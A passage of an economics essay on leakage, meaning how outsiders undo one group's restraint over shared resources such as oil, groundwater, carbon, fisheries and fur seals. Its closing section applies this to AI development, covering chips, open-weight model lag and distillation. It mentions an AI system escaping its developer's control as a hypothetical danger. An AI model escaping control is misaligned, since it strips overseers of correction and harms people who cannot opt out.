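Leakage is more direct in oil fields than in forests because oil moves. Oil sits under pressure in the pores of rock. A well lowers the pressure around it, so oil flows towards it, including from under the neighbour's land. American law traditionally gave the oil to whoever brought it to the surface. An owner who pumped slowly left oil for the neighbours, so owners drilled too many wells and pumped too fast. Fast pumping also wasted oil, because it used up the underground pressure and left some of the oil trapped in the rock.

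The owners could avoid this by appointing one operator for the whole field and sharing the proceeds, which is called unitization. This would leave no outsiders, and in principle everyone could gain. But by 1947, owners had fully unitized only about a dozen of some 3,000 American fields.

In *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (1984), Libecap and Wiggins studied a less demanding alternative, in which owners keep their own wells but agree to limit output. Such agreements were much easier to reach and keep in fields with a few large owners than in fields with many small ones, as the coalition models predict. In *Oil Field Unitization* (1985), the two economists examined why full unitization was so hard to achieve. Owners disagreed about how much oil lay under each lease and therefore about how to divide the proceeds. An owner with a good lease could earn more by staying out than by accepting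 an average share, especially if the neighbours' restraint would let more oil flow to that owner's wells. In the Texas cases they studied, negotiations took years, and some owners dropped out and formed smaller units.

A field divided into several units has the drainage problem along every internal boundary. In the Slaughter field in West Texas, 28 units drilled more than 400 extra wells along their boundaries, at a cost of about $156 million, and injected water to stop oil from crossing. The spending on these wells is some indication of how much the owners expected to lose. Libecap and Wiggins studied contracts, so their work doesn't provide a leakage rate.

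### Groundwater in Kansas

Groundwater also flows towards a pump, but usually much more slowly than oil in a pressurised field. If a farmer pumps less, the water level a few kilometres away may take years to rise.

In 2013 farmers in part of north-west Kansas, an area known as Sheridan 6, adopted a binding limit on their own pumping. Drysdale and Hendricks (2018), in *Adaptation to an Irrigation Water Restriction Imposed through Local Governance*, compared farms inside the area with farms just outside it, before and after the limit. They estimated that the limit reduced water use by 26%, mostly because farmers put less water on the same fields. Farms next to the boundary are a good comparison in most respects because they share the same weather, soils and crop prices, but leakage would also appear there first. If those farms had started pumping more, the 26% estimate would be too high.

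Another Kansas study suggests that this error is small and may even be in the opposite direction. Pfeiffer and Lin (2012), in *Groundwater Pumping and Spatial Externalities in Agriculture*, examined how farmers respond to one another's wells. They used differences in how much the neighbours' permits allowed them to pump, which affect the neighbours' pumping but shouldn't directly affect the farmer's own. Farmers pumped slightly more when their neighbours' pumping drew water away from them, presumably because water left in the ground might not be there next year. This extra pumping accounted for about 2.5% of all pumping. Farmers didn't respond this way to other wells they owned.

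In the ten-user game, an outsider uses more when others hold back. These farmers instead pumped less when their neighbours pumped less, so a limit on some of them should slightly reduce pumping by the others, making leakage slightly negative. The study didn't test that directly, because it covered ordinary variation in pumping and not a new rule.

### Carbon

Carbon leaks mainly when industry relocates and when fuel becomes cheaper for outsiders. To see how large the fuel-price effect could be, suppose that outsiders burn 70% of the world's fuel, and that a 1% fall in the price makes them burn 0.5% more and makes producers supply 1% less. The leakage rate is then 0.35 ÷ (1 + 0.35), or 26%, even if no factory moves. If producers cut supply by only 0.25% when the price falls by 1%, the rate is 58%. The second case is plausible for oil, because a country already producing it cheaply may well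 keep selling at a lower price.

Most forecasts come from models of the whole world economy that include both routes. Murray and colleagues cite a typical range of 5% to 20% from the IPCC's 2001 review. *Climate Change Policy, Market Structure, and Carbon Leakage* (Babiker, 2005) reports rates as high as 130%, meaning that climate policy in rich countries would raise global emissions. Babiker assumed that energy-intensive goods are the same wherever they are made and that large producers have lower unit costs. A small cost difference can then move a whole industry, because each plant that moves makes the new location cheaper for the next. Most other models assume that a product such as steel differs between countries in quality and delivery time, so buyers don't all switch at once.

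Researchers who measured leakage afterwards have mostly found far less. Since 2005 the European Union has required power stations and large factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, checked whether industries with higher carbon costs imported more carbon-intensive goods or exported less, and found no evidence that they did. Multinational companies already have plants outside Europe and could shift production more easily than most. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies*, tracked the emissions of 1,122 of them by region from 2007 to 2014. They found no evidence that those subject to the European rules had shifted production out of Europe.

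Permits were cheap for much of this period, and factories in exposed industries received many of them free. The results therefore show that weak incentives to cut emissions didn't drive industry away, but not what a high price without free permits would do. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, did find that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol led countries with binding targets to increase the carbon contained in their imports from countries without targets by about 8%.

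These studies also test only for relocation, so they could find none even if leakage through fuel prices were 10% or 20%. Cheaper fuel reaches a factory in India whether or not the factory competes with European companies, and it also reaches the companies in the comparison group.

Baylis, Fullerton and Karney (2014), in *Negative Leakage*, argued that total leakage could be below zero. Suppose two industries draw on the same limited supply of workers and capital, and only one pays a carbon tax. The taxed industry's product becomes more expensive, so some customers switch to the other industry, which expands and emits more. But the taxed industry also replaces carbon with labour and equipment, for instance by hiring engineers and installing better furnaces. If those workers and that capital come from the untaxed industry, it shrinks and emits less. In their simplest model, the second effect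 is larger when producers can replace carbon more easily than customers can switch products.

The model leaves out the fuel-price route, a serious omission for a claim about total leakage. Winchester and Rausch (2013), in *A Numerical Investigation of the Potential for Negative Leakage*, tested an earlier version of the argument in larger models and found that the other routes normally outweighed the effect. The effect also depends on the two industries competing for the same workers and capital. That is plausible within one country, but a German steelworks that hires more engineers takes few of them from China.

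### Why the rates differ

| Resource | Rule | Method | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American timber | Limits on federal logging | Market model fitted to past data | 84% of the wood |
| Old-growth forest carbon, Pacific Northwest | Set-aside of 100,000 acres | Simulation | 16% of the carbon |
| Forest in Mexico | Payments to landowners | Comparison with other applicants' land | About 4% on average, above 100% in the poorest communities (mostly members' own shifting) |
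| Forest in Brazil | Soy moratorium | Simulation | 53% within Brazil, 3% abroad |
| Forest in Indonesia | Moratorium on concessions | Comparison across the boundary | None detected nearby |
| Oil in Texas | Joint operation by some owners | Studies of contracts | Not measured |
| Groundwater in Kansas | None (ordinary pumping) | Response to neighbours' wells | Not measured, possibly slightly negative |
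| Carbon, world | Emission limits in some countries | Simulation | Typically 5–20%, up to 130% |
| Carbon, European industry | Emissions permits | Comparison of industries and companies | No relocation detected |

Some of the differences in this table come from the methods. Most of the high rates come from market models, which include distant responses but depend on their assumptions. The studies that found no leakage compared places or companies, so they would have missed a change that affected all of them.

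Leakage also happens differently in oil fields and forests. Oil flows to a neighbour's well without any sale, so an owner who waits to pump can lose oil even if their output is too small to affect the price. Trees don't move, but demand for wood can shift to other forests, depending on whether buyers will accept wood from elsewhere. In Murray and colleagues' formula, if e and d are both 1 and the protected forests supply a tenth as much as all the others, leakage is 48%. If only half of the unmet demand turns to other forests because the protected wood is hard to replace, leakage falls to 24%.

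Substitution can also become easier after a rule takes effect. Murray and Wear (1998), in *Federal Timber Restrictions and Interregional Arbitrage in U.S. Lumber*, found that lumber prices in the Pacific Northwest and the South moved together more closely after the logging limits. Restricting a rare product can cause leakage too. Mahogany has few substitutes, so a buyer who can't get it from one forest in Bolivia will look for it in another, or in Brazil.

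Outsiders must also be able to respond. Southern landowners had trees ready to cut, and American farmers had fields that could switch to soy within a season. A cement company that wants to leave Europe has to build a new plant, which takes years and makes sense only if the company expects the difference in carbon costs to last. People in Mexico's poorest communities may have lacked the cash to respond until the conservation programme supplied it.

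A rule that covers more of the resource leaves fewer places for the activity to go. With e and d again at 1, leakage falls from 48% to 33% if the protected forests supplied as much as all the others before the rule, and to 9% if they supplied nine times as much. By the same formula, a tiny project leaks a larger share of what it saves than a national programme does, although its leakage is small in hectares. The project raises the price only slightly, but a huge number of suppliers respond. This goes against the common defence that small conservation projects are too small to affect the market.

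## What keeps outsiders from undoing a rule?

Outsiders undo a rule when they profit more from taking what members leave behind than from their alternatives. Members can keep outsiders away from the resource, refuse to buy what they take, tax their goods at the border or pay them to stop. Members can also agree to restrain themselves only if outsiders join. Guarding the resource is the most obvious remedy, but often the hardest for members to keep up on their own.

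### Guarding the boundary

In 1991 Chile divided its coast into zones and gave groups of fishermen the right to the shellfish in them. Stocks recovered, which attracted poachers, and the fighting that followed became known as the abalone war.

De Geest, Stranlund and Spraggon (2017) studied the same problem in a laboratory in *Deterring poaching of a common pool resource*, and De Geest (2017) gives the full design in *Three Essays on Defending Common-Pool Resources*. Ninety-six students played in groups of eight for 15 rounds, and each could take up to 12 units a round. The five insiders in each group could chat before every other round, see one another's harvests and fine one another. For each dollar an insider spent on a fine, the person fined lost three. The three outsiders used the same resource but could not talk to or fine anyone. Depending on the group, the insiders could see and fine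 none of the outsiders, one chosen at random each round, or all three.

The insiders would gain almost nothing by cutting back unless they also kept the outsiders out. If all eight users acted separately, each would take 8.05 units and earn 138.9 experimental dollars a round. If the insiders cut back to 3.65 units each, the outsiders would each go up to their limit of 12, and each insider would earn 139.5. The outsiders' increase would offset 54% of the insiders' cut (the leakage rate), and it would offset more without the 12-unit limit. If the insiders also kept the outsiders out completely, each insider would earn 217.9.

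To deter a poacher who cares only about money, the expected fine has to equal the gain from poaching. A fine equal to the gain is enough if insiders see all three outsiders, but it has to be three times the gain if they see only one.

| Outsiders that insiders could see | Average take per outsider | Fine needed, as a share of the gain | Actual fine | Share of the possible gain that insiders achieved |
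|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.83 | – | – | 23% |
| One of three | 7.98 | 300% | 40% | 8% |
| All three | 5.99 | 100% | 13% | 32% |

Insiders who could see one poacher in three did worse than insiders who could see none. Outsiders who never faced a fine took 3.7 units less than would have earned them the most. With occasional fines this restraint faded, and in the second half of the game outsiders took 8.67 units each. De Geest suspects that small, random fines wore down their willingness to hold back. But each version had only four groups, and the difference in poaching between full visibility and none was not statistically significant.

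The fines were low partly because each one cost the insider who imposed it, while all five insiders shared the benefit. Two of the five typically imposed most of the fines on outsiders. Insiders also tended to ignore anyone who took less than about five to seven units.

A stronger sense of ownership helps somewhat. In *Ours, Not Yours*, a later experiment by De Geest, Kidwai and Portillo, some insiders had to earn their place by doing well at a computer task. They fined outsiders more heavily than did insiders who got their places at random, and extreme poaching fell. But the fines were still too small to stop poaching, and minor poaching often went unpunished.

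Government help has had mixed results. *Managing and defending commons*, which covers experiments with Chilean fishers and university students, reports that weak outside monitoring reduced poaching even though theory predicted no effect. But it also reports that poaching hardly changed when users did the monitoring themselves or shared it with the government. In South Africa, De Geest recounts, the government sent a special force to protect abalone, and corrupt members began working with the poachers.

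Members may stop restraining themselves if they cannot keep outsiders out. On the Tanzanian island of Pemba, people steal wood from other communities' mangrove forests. Clark, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of perceptions of forest change and intergroup competition*, asked 423 people in 43 communities how much fuelwood each member should be allowed to cut. Their statistical model compares people who saw no forest loss with people who saw a loss in half of the community's mangroves. Among those who did not fear theft, the preferred monthly limit fell from 2.74 bundles to 2.37. Among those who expected a lot of theft, it rose from 1.26 to 2.75, presumably because they saw little point in saving wood for thieves. These are stated preferences, so actual cutting may differ.

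*The cultural evolution of collective property rights*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, describes a simulation in which groups competing for a resource have to control who has access to it before limits on their own use can take hold.

In Pemba, defence against outsiders means patrols, which take time away from earning a living. In the models of Andrews and colleagues, no single defence is best for a community that suffers from leakage. The community may not have enough time and money to stop all of the damage, so it has to divide them among several partial defences. These can set off cycles in the resource or lead to much stricter property rights. Neighbours can sometimes organise in time. After the government created protected areas in 2015, some nearby communities made agreements to keep displaced woodcutters out of their forests, according to Imperial College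 London's *Believing environmental damage is done by others*.

### Refusing to buy

Nobody can keep outside fleets from fishing in the Atlantic, but those fleets still have to sell their catch. In the 1990s, boats from Belize, Honduras and Panama, which were not members of ICCAT, the commission that manages Atlantic tuna, caught bluefin tuna outside its rules. ICCAT's attempts at persuasion had failed, according to an EU regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

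Members had evidence because bluefin imports had to come with a document recording their origin. ICCAT (1996) noted that these documents showed significant exports from Panama. For Belize and Honduras, ICCAT (1996) also cited sightings of their boats in the Mediterranean during the closed season, when bluefin spawn. Members agreed to ban bluefin imports from all three countries, and the United States put the ban into law with a rule in the Federal Register (1997). Panama had until January 1998 to change its practices.

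Panama reported that it had stopped registering bluefin boats for the area in November 1997, and ICCAT (1999) lifted the ban. Belize took longer, but it revised its laws and began to license and monitor its fleet. ICCAT (2002) reopened the market, while noting that Belize still had more to do.

The bans clearly changed how two governments behaved, but it is harder to tell how many fish they saved. They applied to countries, so the owner of a boat that Panama refuses to register can look for another flag. *Flags for Sale*, a study of 38 possible reasons why foreign fishing boats use certain flags more than others, found that the popular ones belong largely to countries that do little to cooperate with fishery rules, whether or not those countries have ratified the main treaties. If a new flag is cheap and quick to obtain, a ban on one country mostly moves boats to another country's flag.

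Catch documents avoid part of this problem because they travel with the fish. The commission for Antarctic marine life introduced them for toothfish, a valuable deep-water species that boats were taking illegally in the Southern Ocean. Importing members then refused fish without these documents, whatever flag the boat flew. *Trade Restrictions and RFMO Membership*, a set of workshop slides from the eastern Pacific tuna commission (IATTC), lists a fall in illegal catches among the results. Namibia and Vanuatu joined the Antarctic commission, and Belize began to cooperate with it.

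According to the same slides, documented toothfish at first sold for twice the price of undocumented toothfish, and later at a premium of up to 40%. This price gap makes poaching less attractive, but people still bought undocumented fish. Trade measures like this work better when members control a larger share of the market.

Countries can also stop illegally caught fish at port. Under an FAO agreement in force since 2016, member states can turn away foreign boats they suspect of illegal fishing, or let them in only for inspection. A boat can avoid this by landing its fish in a country outside the agreement or moving the catch to a cargo ship at sea.

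DeSombre (2005), in *Fishing under Flags of Convenience*, makes the general case for using market power to bring flag-of-convenience states into fishery agreements, since persuasion has had little success. A shipping registry earns fees from every foreign boat it admits, so it has little reason to impose fishing limits unless boats can't sell their fish without them.

### The Montreal Protocol and the tipping point

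The most successful treaty with a trade ban is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs, the refrigerants and aerosol gases that destroy the ozone layer. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. The treaty also restricted trade in products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could show they met the same limits were exempt.

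The economist Scott Barrett argued in his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft* that such a ban on trade with non-members can change countries' incentives. Each country would otherwise do better by staying out while others protect the ozone layer. Under the ban, countries that stay out lose more trade as the treaty grows. Once enough countries have joined, joining is the better choice even for a country that cares only about itself.

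We can find that point by adding trade to the earlier game of ten countries, in which a country that contributes gives up 10 and every country gains 3. Suppose each trading partner is worth 2 to a country. With free trade, a country has nine partners whether or not it joins, so joining always leaves it 7 worse off. Now let members trade only with members, which leaves outsiders to trade only with one another.

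| Other countries already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 21 |
| 6 | 23 | 24 |
| 7 | 28 | 25 |
| 9 | 38 | 27 |

When six others have joined, a country still does slightly better by staying out. Once seven have joined, the eighth gains 3 by joining, and the ninth and tenth gain more. The game now has two stable outcomes. Either nobody joins and each country gets 18, or everybody joins and each gets 38. The ban alone won't move the ten countries from the first outcome to the second, because the early members would lose heavily.

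The result also depends on how valuable the trade is. If each partner were worth less than about 0.78, the last country would stay out even after the other nine had joined.

Members must also be willing to enforce the trade ban. With eight countries inside, each gives up trade worth 4 with the two outside, and might prefer not to enforce it. Barrett argued that leakage can make the threat of a ban credible. If CFC production could move to non-members and the products could come back as imports, members would lose business and the ozone layer would gain little. Blocking those imports protects members' industry and keeps the rule effective, which gives members a reason to enforce the ban.

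Every UN member state had ratified the protocol by 2009, so the ban on trade with non-members no longer applied to any of them. But countries had other reasons to join too. Rich countries set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and China and India joined after it was created. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, and the expected health benefits were large enough for some countries to act alone. The record fits Barrett's theory, but it can't show how many countries would have joined without the ban.

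A trade ban on outsiders does not stop members from cheating. Smugglers sold CFCs in rich countries in the 1990s. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China.

### Charging at the border

A charge on imports is milder than a ban. In his 2015 paper *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a club of countries that all keep their carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and put a flat tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff penalizes countries for staying outside the club, so it doesn't depend on how much carbon went into a product.

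He tested the idea in a model with 15 regions, carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, free riding undid the club. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent was enough for very broad participation. At $100, even a 10% tariff was not enough to get every region to join.

A higher carbon price is much harder to support with tariffs because the cost of cutting emissions rises faster than the price. As a rough example, suppose that a country emits a billion tonnes a year and that a $25 price would lead it to cut 10%. If the average cost is half the price, or $12.50 a tonne, the cuts cost $1.25 billion a year. If cuts rise in proportion to the price, a $100 price means a 40% cut at an average cost of $50 a tonne, or $20 billion a year, which is 16 times as much. If the country exports $100 billion of goods a year to the club, a 3% tariff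 would collect $3 billion, which is more than the cost of the $25 price and could get the country to accept it. A 10% tariff would collect $10 billion, which is only half the cost of the $100 price and would not be enough.

Members have a reason to impose such a tariff, because they collect the revenue and may push down the price that foreign sellers receive. These gains also make the tariff easy to abuse. The model leaves out retaliation, although an outsider facing a tariff on all its exports would be tempted to impose tariffs in return. Nordhaus recognised that trade law would have to change to permit members' tariffs and forbid retaliation.

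The European Union uses a narrower instrument, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which moved from requiring reports to charging importers on 1 January 2026. It covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers owe certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at a price tied to that of European emission permits, and can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. They cannot buy certificates for 2026 until February 2027. For most of these goods, companies that import no more than 50 tonnes a year are exempt.

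The charge starts very low because European factories still get most of their permits free, and importers receive a matching allowance. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is also the European benchmark, and permits cost €80 each. The full charge would be €160. In 2026 the importer owes 2.5% of that, or €4. The share is due to reach 48.5%, or about €78, by 2030 and the full €160 from 2034. If making the steel emitted 2.5 tonnes instead, the importer would already owe €44 in 2026.

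Europe's carbon charge on imports directly addresses relocation, since a steel company gains less by leaving Europe if it still has to pay for the carbon emitted in making the steel it sells there. The charge does nothing about leakage through fuel prices, and it doesn't help European steelmakers when they sell in other countries. It also gives other countries less reason to adopt climate policy than Nordhaus's tariff would, because it applies only to a few goods, and only to what Europe buys.

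A border charge on carbon gives foreign governments one clear incentive to price carbon themselves. If their exporters are going to pay for carbon anyway, a domestic price keeps the money at home. China extended its emissions trading system to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, though it had its own reasons, and its carbon price is well below Europe's.

Exporters can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and the rest elsewhere, just as soy traders might divide their crop between careful and careless buyers. The carbon recorded at the European border would then fall without any mill changing how it makes steel.

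### Buying out the hunters

Members can also make it more profitable for outsiders to hold back than to hunt. Northern fur seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific, and in the late nineteenth century the United States and Russia controlled most of them. Canadian and Japanese ships hunted the seals in the open sea, where the island owners had no authority. This was very wasteful, because many seals sank before the crew could reach them, and many of those killed were pregnant or nursing females. The herd on the American islands fell from perhaps two million or more to around 200,000.

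In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Great Britain, which acted for Canada, agreed to ban hunting fur seals at sea. The United States and Russia each promised 15% of the skins they took on land to Canada and another 15% to Japan. Japan, which had a small breeding island, shared its skins as well. The Americans also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance.

The payments worked because ending the hunt at sea left more to share. Hunters on land could select young males and spare the breeding females, and a recovering herd could support much larger harvests. An owner that gives away 30% of its skins still ends up with more if the treaty makes its harvest at least 43% larger. By the 1940s there were again well over a million seals.

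Paying people to stop can attract others who want to be paid. To guard against this, the treaty's members also refused to import sealskins from the region without official marks and certificates. London was the main centre for dressing and dyeing the skins, so a ship from a fifth country could have caught seals but would have struggled to sell them.

The payments had settled a dispute over skins, but the bargain ended in 1941 when Japan withdrew, complaining that the larger herd was eating its fish. A new agreement in 1957 restored the ban on commercial hunting at sea.

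The fur seal treaty had few parties and a large surplus to divide, but many conservation programmes have neither. In Pemba, an international forest programme selected 18 wards and planned to pay people there to stop clearing forest. Clark and colleagues report that the money never arrived and that forest cover showed no measurable benefit. Even when payments arrive, they can't hold every coalition together. In the ten-user game, the full coalition earned far too little to give every member as much as it could get by leaving.

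### Waiting for enough members

Countries can avoid the losses of going first by agreeing that a treaty binds nobody until enough of them have joined. In the trade-ban example, a threshold of eight lets a country sign early and lose nothing if the others don't follow. When the eighth signs, each member gets 28 instead of the 18 it would get without a treaty, and the remaining two gain by joining. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from countries that accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption in 1986.

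A threshold can also discourage free riding without a trade ban. In the original contribution game, only four of ten countries join. If nobody has to contribute until all ten have signed, a single country's refusal reduces its payoff from 20 to nothing. The full-participation requirement in McEvoy and colleagues' experiment worked the same way.

Governments, unlike laboratory subjects, can rewrite the rules. If one country refuses, the other nine could go ahead without it and still earn 17 each, while the holdout would get 27. A country that expects the others to go ahead has a strong reason to refuse.

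Leakage can make members' threat to abandon an agreement if one of them leaves more believable. In the ten-user game, nine members earn 149 each, but eight earn only 95 each, less than the 100 they would earn with no agreement. If a treaty requires nine members and one leaves, the other eight therefore have no reason to continue. The one that leaves earns 100, rather than the 756 it would have earned had they continued, so it does better to stay and earn 149. The weakness of this arrangement is that the tenth user still earns 1,344 outside.

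A high threshold also gives power to whoever is needed to reach it. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 countries ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the treaty couldn't take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the EU agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. The threshold did not stop members from leaving later, as Canada did.

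### Where outside pressure works

The remedies that worked best controlled a point the product had to pass through. Atlantic bluefin went mainly to Japan, an ICCAT member; sealskins went to London; and a few chemical companies made CFCs. Export controls on advanced AI chips rely on a similar bottleneck. But the wood that people in Pemba cut for cooking never passes through customs, so thieves can only be stopped in the forest.

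Members also need to be able to tell where a product comes from. They could do this with papers for tuna and official marks for sealskins. The Montreal Protocol's members considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as electronic parts cleaned with CFCs. They gave up the idea because customs officers had no practical way to identify these goods.

Penalties last longer if the people who impose them gain from doing so. Chemical companies in countries that had joined the Montreal Protocol benefited when their competitors' CFCs were stopped at the border. In the poaching experiment, an insider who imposed a fine paid the full cost of imposing it, and most insiders left the fining to others.

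The same self-interest makes outsiders suspicious. A paper listed by FAO (2000) on trade measures to combat illegal fishing calls for an open process that treats countries equally, to allay the fear that such measures are disguised trade barriers. In 1998, the World Trade Organization ruled on a United States ban on shrimp from countries whose boats did not protect sea turtles as American boats had to. The judges accepted the aim of protecting turtles but found that the ban discriminated unfairly between exporting countries. They later accepted a revised version. ICCAT's case for fairness was stronger because its own members faced penalties too. According to NOAA (1996), any excess catch was deducted in full from a member's later quota, and repeated excesses could lead to larger cuts and, as a last resort, import bans.

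Equal treatment can still be unfair to poorer outsiders. Fishing quotas often depend on past catches, so a country that was too poor to build a fleet may have to respect limits that mainly protect other countries' fleets. Some outsiders may have to pay to join, as under the transferable tuna quotas. Europe's border charge has no general exemption for the least developed countries, and Europe keeps the revenue.

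Exempting poorer countries would be kinder, but it could bring back leakage because production could move to them. The Montreal Protocol limited that risk by giving developing countries ten extra years to comply, and only if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year.

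## Is there a shared resource in AI development, and which way does it leak?

AI developers draw on several resources, and each differs from a fish stock in an important way. The table applies Ostrom's two-part test for a shared resource to four candidates and shows which way leakage would likely go if some developers slowed down.

| Candidate | Does one user's take leave less for others? | Is it hard to keep users out? | Likely leakage |
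|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and computing capacity | Yes | No | Positive |
| Customers and skilled staff | Yes, mostly | Yes | Positive |
| Published methods and open-weight models | No | Yes | Negative |
| The safety of everyone exposed to a dangerous system | It depends on where the risk comes from | Yes | Either |

### Chips, customers and staff

AI chips are private goods sold in a market, not an open-access resource. A chip that is training one company's model can't train another's at the same time, and a seller or data centre can turn a buyer away, though chip smuggling shows that this exclusion is imperfect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's capacity in large clusters of AI chips and China about 15%.

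Chips that members stop buying would therefore reach outsiders through lower prices, as fuel does. Suppose that members buy half of all chips and that outsiders buy 1% more when the price falls by 1%. If manufacturers cut production by 1% for each 1% fall in price, outsiders buy a third of the chips that members give up. If manufacturers cut production by only 0.1%, because their factories are already running and expensive to leave idle, outsiders buy 83%. These price responses are invented, but they suggest that leakage would be highest soon after a slowdown and would decline as manufacturers adjusted.

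But slowing down doesn't necessarily free any chips. A developer that stops training larger models can use the same chips to serve customers or do safety research, in which case none become available to outsiders.

Customers are easier to lose, because no developer can stop a rival from making them an offer. A business that switches also helps to pay for the rival's next model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. So substitutes exist, but it is less certain that customers would switch, because a developer that delays its next model can still sell its current one.

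Cutting off access altogether would probably push more users away. Gomes argues that limits on access send users to unsupervised tools and providers, and cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey concerns bans inside companies, so it is only indirect evidence about a slowdown.

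Staff could move toward or away from a developer that slows down. People who want to build the most advanced systems have a reason to leave, while people who worry about those systems have a reason to join. The first group probably matters more to a rival trying to catch up, but that is a guess.

### Methods and models that others can copy

Reading a research paper doesn't use it up, and downloading an open-weight model leaves the same file for the next user. Published methods and open-weight models therefore fail the first part of Ostrom's test. A leading developer that slows down gives followers less to copy and leaves no unused share for them to take.

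Followers copy rivals by reading their papers, building on published weights and learning from their products what is possible. They may also train their own models on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation. OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of this in early 2025. More recently, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible reason for that model's weakness at hacking. This could happen because a follower can learn only from the answers a rival's model gives, and American developers block many hacking requests. But neither the accusation nor the article's suggestion shows how much of a follower's ability comes from copying.

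Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose parameters stay private. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This standard is generous, because the open-weight model had to come out ahead in only 5% of the samples that Epoch AI drew from the benchmark scores. If the open-weight model must have a higher score outright, the lag grows to six months.

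The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) looks only at hacking. It compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks against computer networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the simulated attacks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3 on Epoch's index of hacking ability.

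| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, models from 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The true gap is probably wider than the general index shows. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the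 strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed by a wide margin, according to The Decoder.

AISI also warns that its result covers only hacking and does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Open-weight developers are not the same group as outsiders, since a closed developer can decline to sign a pledge and an open-weight developer can sign one.

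### If the leader slowed down

A larger problem is that the leaders kept advancing throughout these measurements. A follower's progress comes partly from its own work and partly from copying, and the lag does not show how much comes from each.

Suppose the leader makes 12 units of progress a year and the follower is 4 units, or four months, behind. Both advance at the same speed, so the gap stays the same. The follower makes some of its progress unaided and the rest by copying, which contributes less as the gap closes and nothing once the follower catches up. Three followers with the same four-month lag would then respond very differently.

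| Follower's own progress a year | If the leader slows from 12 to 9 | If the leader stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Slows to 9 and stays behind | Approaches the leader's level but never passes it |
| 6 | Slows to 9 and stays behind | Draws level in about 5½ months, then continues at 6 |
| 11 | Draws level in about 19 months, then continues at 11 | Draws level in about 4 months, then continues at 11 |

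The follower slows down in all six cases, so leakage is negative in each. But negative leakage alone doesn't make the slowdown effective. If the follower can make 11 units a year unaided, the leader's cut of 3 eventually slows the world's most advanced system by only 1 unit a year, and the follower then controls that system.

Chips and customers freed by the leader's slowdown would also speed up the follower's own progress. In the middle row, the leader can slow to 9 units a year without losing its lead only as long as the follower makes less than 9 by itself.

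A slower leader may also give defenders less warning. AISI treats the lag as time for them to prepare before anyone can download a model that does what only closed models can do today. In the middle row, with the leader at 9, the gap shrinks to 2 units, so the warning falls from four months to less than three.

### Exposure to a dangerous system

An AI system that escaped its developer's control, or helped someone build a weapon, could harm people who had never used it. Safety is like the atmosphere in this respect, because nobody can opt out of the danger. It is harder to settle whether one developer's risk-taking leaves less safety for everyone else.

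If five developers each have an independent 2% chance a year of causing a disaster, the combined chance is about 10%, and any one of them can reduce it by about two percentage points by stopping. Carbon dioxide is similar, since every tonne adds to the total. But the danger may come only from the most advanced system. In that case, a developer far behind adds no risk by advancing, and a leader that stops reduces the risk only until someone overtakes it.

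Outsiders might respond to members' caution by taking more risks, because the winner keeps most of the gains while everyone shares the danger. Or they might become more careful, if they had been cutting corners only to keep up. Formal models support both possibilities.

### A race in which care costs speed

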